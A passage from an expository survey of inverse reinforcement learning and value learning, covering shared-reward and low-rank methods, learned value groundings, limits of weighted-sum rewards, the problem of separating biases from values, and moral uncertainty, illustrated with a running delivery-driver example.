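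*Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis* (Li and Burdick, 2017) applies a similar idea to one person doing several tasks. It assumes that the person has a baseline reward for every state and changes it as little as possible to complete each task. The learner can then separate shared rewards from task rewards, even when it knows neither, by looking for the split with the smallest task-specific changes.

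In simulated path planning over hilly ground, this made the learned rewards much more accurate. The version that was most accurate on average used a penalty that tolerates a few large changes, which suits tasks that differ mainly in their destination. Li and Burdick also applied the method to patients with spinal cord injuries who were leaning in directions given by a physician. The 100 correlations between the learned rewards and an "ideal" reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.50, and 41 were negative. The method may have failed, or the patients may not have been pursuing the ideal reward.

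A shared distribution can also mislead the learner. If half of a firm's drivers have weights near 1 and half near 10, a single bell curve fitted to their weights will pull the first estimate for any new driver towards 5.5, a weight none of the others has.

### A few patterns behind many people's choices

Tran and colleagues make a more specific assumption about how people differ. They study many people in the same environment, such as commuters who weigh speed, cost and crowding differently, and assume that a few patterns underlie everyone's choices. For person i, the log-odds of taking action a rather than a fixed reference action a₀ are

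log(πᵢ(a|s) ÷ πᵢ(a₀|s)) = Wᵢ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + Wᵢₖφₖ(s,a)

The patterns φ are the same for everyone, and each person has their own k weights W. If we put the log-odds in a table with one row per person, the table has *rank* at most k, meaning every row is a weighted sum of the same k rows.

This greatly reduces how many numbers the learner has to estimate. With 1,000 commuters, 1,000 stations and 3 options at each station, it would have to estimate 2 million separate log-odds. With three patterns, it estimates 6,000 numbers for the patterns and 3 for each commuter, or 9,000 in total.

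The algorithm has two stages. In the first, the learner predicts people's recorded actions and adjusts the patterns and everyone's weights together until the predictions fit. In the second, it computes a reward from each pattern by subtracting the part that comes from what happens next, then combines the k rewards using each person's weights. The second stage takes more computation, but the learner runs it once per pattern instead of once per person.

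Pooling also helps predict a person's choices in places they have never visited, provided that the weights of the people who do visit differ enough. Suppose there are two patterns, and everyone who uses a certain station gives both a weight of 1. If their log-odds of taking the bus there are 3, the two patterns' values at that station must add up to 3, but the learner can't determine each value separately. It therefore can't predict the choice of a commuter with weights of 2 and 0. If another visitor has weights of 1 and 0 and log-odds of 1, the first pattern's value must be 1 and the second's 2, so the commuter's log-odds would be 2.

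Tran and colleagues generalize this with a coverage condition, which requires that any error compatible with the low rank change the predicted choices of at least one person in a state that person visits. They tested the condition by deleting observations from the people who contributed most to learning one pattern in certain states. This increased the error in that pattern much more than deleting the same number of observations without targeting those people.

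The method's normalisation rule fixes an average of the rewards in each state. This average has to be the same for everyone, which is a substantive assumption about people. If one commuter hates a station whatever they do there, the learner has to attribute the dislike to the trains that go there. It may then mispredict the commuter's choices if those trains change their route.

Tran and colleagues tested the method on navigation through four rooms, highway driving and a recommender system whose users tire of a topic. Using 500 decisions from each of 128 people, they measured the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that a person had never visited but others had.

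| Method | Highway | Four rooms | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared patterns | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Each person separately | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four groups of people | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

The method took only about 1.8 times as long with 128 people as with 8. In the recommender, each user's favourite genre was also withheld, which pushed users towards unfamiliar states. The rewards from shared patterns still led to good policies, while those from two methods that treated people separately did worse the further users moved from their old behaviour.

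All the data was synthetic, and the experiments used a shortcut that the guarantees don't cover. The probabilities of the actions in a state must sum to 1, and the term that ensures this doesn't split neatly into patterns. The exact method therefore needs a separate calculation for each person. The shortcut leaves the term out of the second stage, and Tran and colleagues say this omission has little or no effect on the learned rewards.

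The method also doesn't determine what each pattern means. Replacing two patterns with their sum and difference, and adjusting everyone's weights to match, would leave every prediction unchanged. The method can show that two commuters differ along some dimension, but not that this dimension is a concern about crowding.

### Values with names

An agent that has to explain its choices, or let someone adjust them, needs values that people can recognise. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a list of named values. The learner first finds a *grounding* for each value, a function that scores how far an action or state serves it. It then finds each person's *value system*, their overall ranking of the options, by estimating how much weight they give to each value. Holgado-Sánchez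 and colleagues assume that people share the groundings but have different weights.

In the paper's running example, a traveller chooses between a route through the city and a motorway. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For someone who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route is worth 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. This person takes the motorway even though they care more about efficiency and the city route is more efficient. The weights also depend on the units. If the learner measured sustainability in units half the size, its scores would double and the same person's weights would be 2 and 0.5.

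Demonstrations alone are a poor way to learn a grounding. If someone pursuing a value always picks action a over b and c, any function that scores a highest will fit, and the learner can't tell whether b serves the value better than c. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore have judges compare pairs of trajectories and report how much better one of them serves the value. The report is a number between 0 and 1:

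y = exp(A(τ)) ÷ (exp(A(τ)) + exp(A(τ′)))

where A(τ) and A(τ′) are the scores of the two trajectories. This has the same form as the exponential choice model, but y is now a measure of strength. A report of 0.88 means that the scores differ by 2. If a chain of comparisons links all the trajectories, the learner can recover their scores up to a constant.

The method learns the weights from demonstrations. It starts with a guess, works out how often someone with those weights would take each action in each state, and compares that with how often the real person does. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the difference and repeats.

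The first test was a simulated fire in a tall building, with 1,200 states and 7 actions. The two values were professionalism, meaning good firefighting practice, and proximity, meaning saving lives at all costs. Evacuating people from a fierce fire serves proximity but may go against professionalism. After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learned groundings ranked random pairs of trajectories correctly at least 98.7 per cent of the time, whatever the weights on the two values. The learner then recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002.

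These conditions were favourable because the simulated firefighters behaved exactly as the model assumes and the learner had access to their full policies. A log of a real person's behaviour would contain only a sample of what they do.

### How each choice narrows the weights

One can picture a person's weights as a point in a space with one dimension per value. If someone chooses an option with value totals x over another with totals y, their weights must satisfy

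w · (x − y) ≥ 0

The weights that satisfy this form a *half-space*, the region on one side of a flat boundary. On the boundary, the two options are equally good. The traveller's choice of the motorway gives −0.3w₁ + 0.8w₂ ≥ 0, where w₁ is the weight on efficiency and w₂ the weight on sustainability, so efficiency can count at most about 2.67 times as much as sustainability. Each further choice can rule out more weights, and an agent that can ask questions can choose where the next boundary falls.

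A choice can narrow the range of possible weights for a value only if the options differ on that value. Suppose the delivery driver also cares about disturbing residents at night and gives each unit of noise a weight of u. If both routes are equally noisy, noise cancels out of every comparison. The three trips still place the weight on risk between 7.5 and 12.5, but u could be anything. More trips on these routes could narrow the range for risk, but no number of them would narrow the range for u.

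The same problem can occur when the routes do differ in noise. Suppose the short route always adds 2 units of noise along with its 4 units of risk. The medicine and repair trips then show only that 4w + 2u lies between 30 and 50. A driver who gives risk a weight of 10 and ignores noise fits this, and so does one who ignores risk and gives noise a weight of 20. Now suppose the city opens a road that takes the same time but has 4 fewer units of risk and 2 more of noise. It is worth 40 more to the first driver and 40 less to the second.

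Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' second test shows this effect. Simulated travellers crossed a network of 714 road segments taken from a map of Shanghai, and each traveller weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency differently. Cars use less fuel and take less time on faster roads, so the more sustainable roads are usually also the more efficient ones. The table lists the weights in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency. It also shows how often the learned weights ranked random pairs of trips correctly.

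| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The learned weights reproduced every traveller's route choices, apart from ties between equally good routes. In the last row, however, the learner gave sustainability a weight of 0.15 for someone who didn't care about it. The error doesn't affect this person's usual journeys, but it misranks one in twenty random pairs of trips. It could matter more if the link between fuel and time weakened, for example if many of the cars were electric.

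### Groups that share values but weigh them differently

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to a whole society. Their method learns one grounding for each value, a few sets of weights, and an assignment of each person to one of those sets. It uses evidence from every group to learn the same groundings, whereas earlier methods that sort demonstrations by intention fit a separate reward to each group.

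The learner has to balance two aims. *Representativeness* is how often a group's weights rank pairs of trajectories as its members do. *Conciseness* is how much the two most similar groups disagree, so it falls when the learner creates near-duplicates. The learner looks for the groups and weights that minimise

(1 − representativeness) ÷ (1 + conciseness)

using the groundings that agree best with people's judgements about each value.

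The SVSL-P algorithm starts with comparisons collected in advance. Each person says which of two trajectories they prefer overall and which better serves each value. The learner then alternates between assigning people to groups and updating the groundings and weights. Meanwhile, it trains an agent that can follow any set of weights, and regularly asks people about the agent's own trajectories.

SVSL-P was tested on a smaller firefighter problem, with 15 simulated people who had five different sets of weights, and on a car that has to balance reaching its destination with safety and comfort. The car problem had 28 people and 14 sets of weights. The table compares SVSL-P with SVSL, which uses only comparisons collected in advance, and with PbMORL, an earlier method that collects comparisons of the agent's trajectories but doesn't form groups as it learns. Each number is the share of new comparisons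 that the method predicted correctly.

| Comparison | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters: overall preference | 0.915 | 0.922 | 0.968 |
| Firefighters: professionalism | 0.860 | 0.863 | 0.967 |
| Firefighters: proximity | 0.858 | 0.920 | 0.951 |
| Car: overall preference | 0.771 | 0.890 | 0.908 |
| Car: reaching the destination | 0.775 | 0.884 | 0.886 |
| Car: safety | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.883 |
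| Car: comfort | 0.628 | 0.649 | 0.748 |

SVSL-P found four or five groups of firefighters, close to the true five, but only four to six groups in the car problem. The method is partly meant to merge people with similar weights, and it still predicted 91 per cent of their overall preferences. Its policies were less exact, with only 47 per cent of those for the firefighter groups among the best achievable, though the others came close.

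If the learner has no comparisons for each value, it needs another way to keep the components the same for everyone. The workshop paper *Learning From Diverse Experts* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes *reward consensus*. It builds on *IQ-Learn* (2021), which learns a person's action values directly from demonstrations and derives the reward from those action values. The new version, multi-objective inverse soft-Q learning, infers a list of rewards for each expert, one per objective, and penalises differences between the experts' lists.

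The penalty resembles Gleave and Habryka's, but it applies to the components of the reward, so the experts can still weigh those components differently. It also lets the learner combine the components with weights that no expert had. If some demonstrations have no label showing the expert's weights, a second network predicts the weights. Yang and colleagues report near-expert performance when every demonstration has a label and competitive results when labels are few and unreliable.

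*Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) has a similar aim. Its method takes one set of demonstrations that favours speed and another that favours saving energy, and generates a range of policies that compromise between the two.

### Compromises that no weights can explain

All the methods above for named values assume that people add up their values using fixed weights, but some reasonable choices don't fit this assumption. Suppose a driver can take a fast route that scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, a safe route that scores 0 and 10, or a compromise that scores 4 and 4.

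| Weights on speed and safety | Fast route (10, 0) | Safe route (0, 10) | Compromise (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

If the weights sum to 1, the compromise is always worth 4 and the better of the other two routes is always worth at least 5, so no positive weights make the compromise the best choice. For that to be possible, the compromise would have to be better than a half-and-half mixture of the other two routes. A compromise of (6, 6), for example, would be the best choice whenever both weights were between 0.4 and 0.6.

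A driver who always picks (4, 4) is easy to understand, since it is the only route that isn't terrible in one respect. But a learner that assumes weighted sums will get this driver's values badly wrong. If it rules out negative weights, the exponential model fits best when both weights are zero, and the model then predicts that the driver will take the compromise only a third of the time. If it allows negative weights, it infers that the driver dislikes both speed and safety, because (4, 4) has the smallest total.

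Arguably, the driver is making a mistake, because tossing a coin between the fast and safe routes would score 5 for each value on average, which is better than 4 for both. This argument is convincing if the driver makes the trip every day and cares only about yearly totals. It is much less convincing for a single trip, because either result of the toss leads to a route that scores 0 for one of the values.

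Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study rules for sequential decisions that rank policies by their expected totals on several rewards. They prove that if a single reward that depends only on the current state and action ranks all policies as such a rule does, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards also gives that ranking. The result is closely related to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining the preferences of a group.

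Apart from trivial cases, the theorem excludes several familiar rules:

- judging a policy by its worst total, which would favour (4, 4)
- putting one value strictly first and using the second only to break ties
- counting how many values reach a set minimum
- improving one value as far as possible once another has reached a minimum

Suppose an agent following the first rule repeatedly chooses between one unit of speed and one unit of safety. It wants to make its smaller total as large as possible, so it should pick whichever it has less of so far. As with norms about the order of events, an ordinary reward can't express this unless the state records the running totals.

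The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies, and the result is different if only the best policy matters. Skalse and Abate point out that every fixed policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. A learner could give the compromise route a reward of 1 and the others 0, which would fit the driver's behavior perfectly. But that reward covers only one road and doesn't show how the driver weighs speed against safety, so it would be useless in another town. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because programs often fail to find the best policy, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

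The driver's choice also makes sense if the first few units of each value matter more than later ones. If we add the square roots of the scores, the compromise is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and each extreme is worth about 3.2. A learner could use these square roots as features when one choice determines the whole trip. Over a longer sequence, it would need the running totals again, because the square root of a total isn't the sum of the square roots of its parts.

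The tests on societies can't show how often this matters. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues based every simulated person's preferences on a weighted sum of values, so nobody in their data could prefer a compromise like (4, 4). They suggest studying weights that depend on context and ways of combining values other than sums.

### Whether a grounding matches its name

The designer names a learned grounding, but the features and the judges' comparisons determine its content. In the Shanghai test, the researchers defined comfort by a cost that was higher on faster roads. The learner recovered this definition almost perfectly, which shows that the method can learn the scores it is taught, but not that passengers find slow roads comfortable.

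Correlated values make a mistaken grounding hard to notice. If fuel use and travel time rank nearly all ordinary trips the same way, a grounding for sustainability could rely mostly on time and still agree with the judges on most comparisons. The learner needs comparisons in which the slower trip uses less fuel.

A grounding can also agree with people's judgements and still lead to poor actions. In the smaller firefighter problem, SVSL's groundings agreed with the simulated people's judgements about 86 per cent of the time. But for the least favourable weights, the policies it produced fell short of the best achievable by an average of 45 points over ten runs, compared with 0.12 for SVSL-P. An agent that maximises a learned score will seek out situations where that score is too high, and comparisons collected in advance may include few of them. This is a good reason to ask people about the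 agent's own trajectories, as SVSL-P does.

The assumption of a shared grounding is harder to defend. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues think it holds well enough in some fields, such as medicine, but give fairness as a counterexample, which some people understand as balanced give and take and others as an equal division of work. A learner that assumes people mean the same thing by a value will mistake differences in meaning for differences in weight.

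Suppose half of the 4 units of risk on the short route come from pedestrians who cross against the lights. One driver counts all 4 units with a weight of 10. A second driver uses the same weight but counts only 2 units, because this driver thinks pedestrians who ignore the lights are responsible for themselves. On the short route, the second driver behaves exactly like someone who counts all 4 units with a weight of 5, so the learner will infer a weight of 5. Now suppose another short cut also saves 10 minutes and adds 4 units of risk, but everyone there crosses on green. The learner will predict that the second driver takes it when carrying a repair part, because 30 is more than 4 × 5, but the driver will take the long route, as the first driver would.

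## Why some weights stay open however much is observed

Some weights would stay open even if a learner could watch a driver forever. The driver may never have faced the trade-off, or may make systematic mistakes that look like values. The driver may also be unsure what matters, or be one of several people who want different things. The two values may even have no exact rate of exchange. A learner might report the same range in all these cases, say 7.5 to 12.5, but the remedies differ, and in some cases no further trip would help.

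### A trade-off nobody has made

Suppose the van's camera films every front door it passes, and the driver gives each filmed household a weight of v because of privacy concerns. Both routes across town pass the same number of doors, so v doesn't affect which one the driver takes, and we can't learn anything about v however many trips we observe.

Then the city opens a lane that is 10 minutes faster than the long route. It adds no risk to pedestrians, but it puts 6 more households in view. With a repair part on board, the lane is worth 30 − 6v more than the long route, so it is the better choice only if v is below 5.

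This kind of open weight is the easiest to settle. One repair trip after the lane opens would show whether v is above or below 5, and trips with other parcels would narrow the range further. The firm could also ask the driver. Records from other drivers help only if the learner assumes that people who care similarly about pedestrians also care similarly about privacy.

A learner can also miss that a weight is open. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, points out that choices reveal payoffs only relative to the options people had and what they knew. If the learner's features omit privacy, it will report no uncertainty about privacy and will recommend the lane for every parcel.

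### Values or mistakes

Suppose a near miss has made the driver too afraid of the short route, so that its 4 extra units of risk seem like 8. The three trips then put 8w between 30 and 50, so w is between 3.75 and 6.25. A driver with a weight of 5 who thinks every risk is twice its true size makes the same choices as a driver with a weight of 10 who judges risk correctly. An agent with accurate risk figures needs to know which driver it is working for, because with the repair part, a weight of 10 favours the long route by 10 and a weight of 5 favours the short route by 10.

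Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward and a *planner*, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy and contains all the person's biases and skill. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the reward is.

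Each pair in this table reproduces all three of the driver's trips. The long route again counts as zero.

| Reward for the short route | How the driver chooses | Best route for the repair part under this reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10m − 40 | Takes the better route and judges risk correctly | Long |
| 10m − 20 | Takes the better route but sees twice the real risk | Short |
| Zero, like every other reward | Follows a fixed habit | Either |
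| 1 with medicine, −1 with the other parcels | Takes whichever route has the higher immediate reward | Long |
| 40 − 10m | Always takes the worse route | Short |

Further observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the learner knows the person's whole policy. Adding environments doesn't help either, because a planner can behave in any way in each new one. Mindermann and Armstrong also use an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever policy the agent follows, there is some reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

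### Whether simplicity helps

The last three rows of the table look absurd, but a preference for simple explanations is not enough to rule them out. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it with one short extra step, applying the planner to the reward, so the behaviour is at most slightly more complex than the simplest such pair. Building the fixed-habit pair from the behaviour takes only a few more lines of code, so that pair is close to the minimum complexity.

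Adding two minus signs to a program for the driver's real reward and planner turns it into a program for the reversed pair in the last row. Simplicity alone therefore can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. Both results assume a programming language in which these operations are short, since a contrived language could make any pair simple.

Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the pair people would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, mainly because a reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, so picking one reasonable pair adds information that the behaviour doesn't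 contain.

Critics reply that a complex explanation can still be the simplest one available. Human behaviour is complex, and the shortest program that generates it may compute it from the person's real reward and real planner. If so, the fixed-habit pair contains the real pair and is slightly longer. The critics add that the same argument would apply to physics, since one could "explain" the universe by treating its entire history as the initial condition and adding laws that do nothing, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

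The physics case is different because physicists want to predict what happens, including in new experiments, whereas a planner and a reward can predict a person perfectly and still be the wrong split. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* makes a similar distinction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict it. Someone who wants to satisfy a person's preferences needs to find the right ones, and good predictions don't show that they have. The critics' point also doesn't rule out the reversed pair, whether or not they are right about the other pairs.

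### Assumptions that separate bias from value

A learner can rule out the most absurd pairs by assuming that people are reasonably competent, but that still leaves more similar ones, such as the two drivers with weights of 5 and 10. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that attributes the late nights to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys them, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

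Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, so several tasks provide evidence about one planner. That assumption doesn't exclude the reversed pair, so they added another, either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows the true reward in some tasks. In the version with known rewards, a neural network first learns to imitate the person's planning on those tasks. The learner then searches for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the person's behaviour on the other tasks.

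Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated people navigating a grid with biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this loss outweighed the gain from learning. They also note that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. Varied tasks therefore make it less safe to assume a single planner, even though they help a learner to identify a reward.

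A known bias can even help the learner. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person keeps away from a hole whatever the rewards beyond it are worth. An optimist risks falling in and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can tell which reward is larger.

The firm could compare the delivery driver's estimates of accident rates with the records, or put up signs with the real figures. A driver with a weight of 5 would then start taking the short route with repair parts, while a driver with a weight of 10 would carry on as before. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies this kind of gap, where an agent's behaviour only partly shows what it believes, and therefore what it would do under changed conditions.

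This test works because everyone agrees that a false belief about accidents is a mistake. It is harder to tell whether a driver who takes more care over risks to children than over equal risks to adults is showing a bias or a preference. The essay *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* argues that no simple definition can separate the two unless it connects with human judgement, though it suggests that a few assumptions may be enough.

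### Alice and Bob

Even someone with no biases may not know how much a value should count. Suppose Alice and Bob both drive for the firm. Bob gives a unit of risk a weight of 10 and is certain of it. Alice thinks the right weight is either 5 or 15, each equally likely. She maximises the expected reward, so she values the short route at 10m − 40, as Bob does. They will always choose the same route, and even if both chose noisily, each would take the short route as often as the other.

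Now suppose someone finds a moral argument that would convince Alice that 15 is correct. She would then want the long route with medicine, because 50 − 60 is −10. Bob's values don't depend on the argument, so he would still want the short route. An agent that had learned a weight of 10 for each of them would still serve Bob well but would fail Alice. The same can happen with whole utility functions, if Alice divides her credence among several and Bob values their sum weighted in those proportions.

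One objection is that Alice would behave differently from Bob because she would try to find out the weight. Without knowing it, she takes the short route with medicine, for an expected reward of 10. If she could find out first, she would take the short route if the weight is 5, for a reward of 30, and the long route if it is 15, for a reward of 0. Her expected reward would then be 15. The information would add 5 to her expected reward on that trip alone, equivalent to one minute of a medicine delivery, and nothing to Bob's. A learner that saw her stop for advice could tell them apart. A learner that modelled Alice's whole mind might even predict her response to moral arguments from unrelated behaviour, such as how she eats breakfast.

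However, Alice may have nowhere to look for the right weight. If nobody knows it, she has no reason to stop and seek advice, and she behaves the same as Bob while the learner watches. Real people may be in this position about only a few questions, but one such weight is enough to mislead an agent. This reply is convincing against the point about seeking advice. It is less clear whether it answers the broader point, because a learner with a good enough model of Alice might detect her doubts even while she does nothing about them.

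Conversation would close much of the gap, because an agent that comes across a new argument can tell Alice about it and see whether she changes her mind. Until then, it can treat her and Bob alike, as long as it records that her 10 is provisional. People seldom handle moral doubt by calculating expected values, so Alice's routes may not reflect her credences accurately.

### Doubts that experience resolves

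*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a kind of doubt that is easier to handle. Its example is someone who tries several genres of film before deciding that they like thrillers most. The viewer learns how good each choice was, but the observer sees only the choices.

Suppose the observer knows only that the viewer's average loss per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks towards zero. It can do well by assuming that the viewer's latest choice is the best option. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for a single repeated choice, the total loss from this strategy is at most 1 more than the limit on the viewer's total loss. But they prove that no method is guaranteed to learn how much better one option is than another. For example, once a viewer has settled on thrillers, the observer sees the same choices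 whether the viewer finds comedies nearly as good or unbearable.

An observer who knows the sum of the rewards can learn the sizes of the differences if the viewer's choices approach the exponential model and stay noisy.

Alice is worse off than the viewer. She can see how long a trip took and whether anyone got hurt, but nothing that happens on the road shows her how much a unit of risk should count.

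### Uncertainty and disagreement

Suppose a learner assigns probability one half to a weight of 1 and one half to a weight of 10. This split may represent uncertainty about a single driver's weight, or two drivers with different weights who each make half the trips. With a repair part, the short route is worth 26 at a weight of 1 and −10 at a weight of 10, so its average value is 8 in both cases.

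If there is only one driver, the 8 is an expected value calculated while that driver's weight is uncertain. A grocery trip would reveal the weight, since a driver with a weight of 1 would take the short route and a driver with a weight of 10 the long one. If there are two drivers, the learner already knows both weights, and a grocery trip shows only who was driving. The 8 then comes from setting one person's gain against the other's loss. That needs a justification, and so does treating a unit of reward as equally important for both.

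The difference affects what an agent should do. Two drivers who prefer different routes might reasonably take turns, so that each gets their preferred route half the time. With a single driver, alternating between the routes guarantees that half the repair trips take the wrong one.

More information can still resolve some disagreements. If the driver with a weight of 10 has read studies of how badly pedestrians get hurt and the other has not, sharing the studies may bring their weights closer together. If people still disagree once they agree on all the facts, someone has to decide whose values count and how. One proposal is for an agent to rely only on judgements that nearly everyone shares. Both drivers favour the short route for medicine, so the agent could take it, but this approach doesn't settle which route to take for repair parts or groceries.

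### Values with no exact exchange rate

So far, each person has had an exact weight or believed there was one to find. Suppose instead that the driver thinks hard about a parcel for which a minute is worth 4 and finds neither route better. The routes might be equally good, which would make w exactly 10. But if a minute were worth 4.1, the short route would gain 1, which should make it better if the two had been equal. If the driver still finds neither route better, the routes weren't equally good when a minute was worth 4.

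The philosopher Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two such options can be *on a par*, meaning they are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. To support the claim that they are comparable, she imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly better than the one before, that runs from a talentless one to Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly a greater artist than the talentless sculptor. One small improvement surely can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

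Critics are suspicious of this argument because it resembles the argument that a heap of sand is still a heap after any number of single grains have been removed. John Broome argues that such cases are vague, so it can be neither true nor false that the short route is better, just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Donald Regan defends the view that values are fully comparable, which suggests that there is an exact rate and the driver doesn't know it. Chang replies to the vagueness view that we lose nothing by stipulating whether the man counts as bald, but a hard choice between two careers seems to remain unresolved even after we stipulate an answer.

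These views imply different ways of settling the weight. If the driver doesn't know the rate, more thought or information could reveal it. If the rate is vague, someone can set it anywhere within the vague range without making a mistake. If the routes are on a par, there is no exact rate to discover, though Chang argues in later work that people can create a reason to choose one option by committing to it. An agent probably couldn't make that commitment on the driver's behalf.

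Behaviour is poor evidence for choosing between these views. Suppose the routes are on a par whenever a minute is worth between 3 and 5. A driver who picks on a whim might take each route half the time across that range, whereas ordinary noise would make the short route gradually more common as minutes became more valuable. But if a driver habitually took the short route only above 4, the choices would show no sign of the range. The learner would report a weight of 10 and grow more confident with every trip, although the driver's values are not that precise.

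### From what people do to what they ought to value

Mindermann and Armstrong connect their theorem with David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without further assumptions. A learner needs an assumption about the planner to infer the driver's values from the driver's routes. It needs a separate assumption to conclude that those values are right. Even if it knew for certain that the driver gives risk a weight of 10, that would not show that pedestrians' safety deserves a weight of 10.

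It seems logically correct that behaviour can't complete either step by itself, but it can still be good evidence. If we assume that experienced drivers usually weigh risk about right, then an average weight of 10 among a thousand of them supports 10. The dispute is over which assumptions to accept. Proponents of *evolutionary debunking arguments* challenge this one on the grounds that natural selection favoured values that helped people reproduce, whether or not those values were morally correct. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad examine how such arguments bear on technical methods for aligning AI with human values.

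People make these judgements about each other all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to them too, Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they didn't get from observation alone. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Reflection, testimony and idealised preferences are ways of drawing on them.

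Reflection can expose errors that a person's routes would not. Suppose the driver gives risk a weight of 10 near home and 5 across town. On noticing this, the driver may decide that the neighbourhood shouldn't matter and settle on a single weight. Rawls called the result of adjusting judgements and principles until they fit together *reflective equilibrium*. Mindermann and Armstrong object that such methods are underdefined. They cite a study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A defender of reflection could welcome that result, since good arguments should change minds, though it would be more worrying if an argument for the other side had changed them back.

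Testimony is more direct, because a driver who admits to being too nervous on a certain road identifies a choice as a mistake, which the learner could not do from the choice alone. Taken at face value, a few such remarks would rule out most of the absurd pairs. But speaking is also behaviour, and for any reward there is some planner that could produce the same words, so the learner has to assume that the driver is sincere and has some self-knowledge. This assumption is modest but not always safe. Mindermann and Armstrong point to evidence that people overlook their own biases and that the order of questions affects how they describe their values.

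Others hold that a person's real values are what they would want if they knew more and thought longer. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* (2025) considers this view under the names reflective equilibrium and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). On this view, Alice's real weight is whichever of 5 and 15 she would eventually accept, and her present routes are only indirect evidence of it. The essay also considers the possibility of an objective morality that conflicts with what people want, in which case even the preferences she would reach this way might be wrong.

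Nobody can demonstrate idealised preferences, so an agent would have to predict them, and its designer would have to decide which changes to a person count as improvements. Alice might settle on a weight of 5 after hearing the arguments in one order and 15 after hearing them in another. Her idealised weight would then be open too, unless there were an independent reason to prefer one order.

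## Choosing when candidate rewards share a scale

An agent that takes over the van has to act even if some weights are still uncertain. Suppose it can choose between two routes that are equal except that one crosses a private courtyard, causing 2 units of intrusion on the residents, and the other uses a street, adding 1 unit of risk to pedestrians. We can set the weight on risk at 10, in the middle of the range inferred from the driver's trips. None of those trips involved privacy, so the weight on intrusion is less certain. The agent has a credence of 0.9 that it is 1 and 0.1 that it is 20.

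| Route | Cost if the privacy weight is 1 | Cost if the privacy weight is 20 | Expected cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtyard | 2 | 40 | 5.8 | 30 |
| Street | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The *regret* of a route is how much worse it is than the best route, given the true weight. The courtyard has the lower expected cost and the street has the lower maximum regret, so the choice depends on the decision rule. All the rules below assume that a cost of 40 under one candidate weight is four times as bad as a cost of 10 under the other. Competing moral theories may not share a scale in this way.

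### Acting on the average

The most common rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected reward:

maximise, over policies π: sum over candidates i of P(wᵢ) × (wᵢ · μ)

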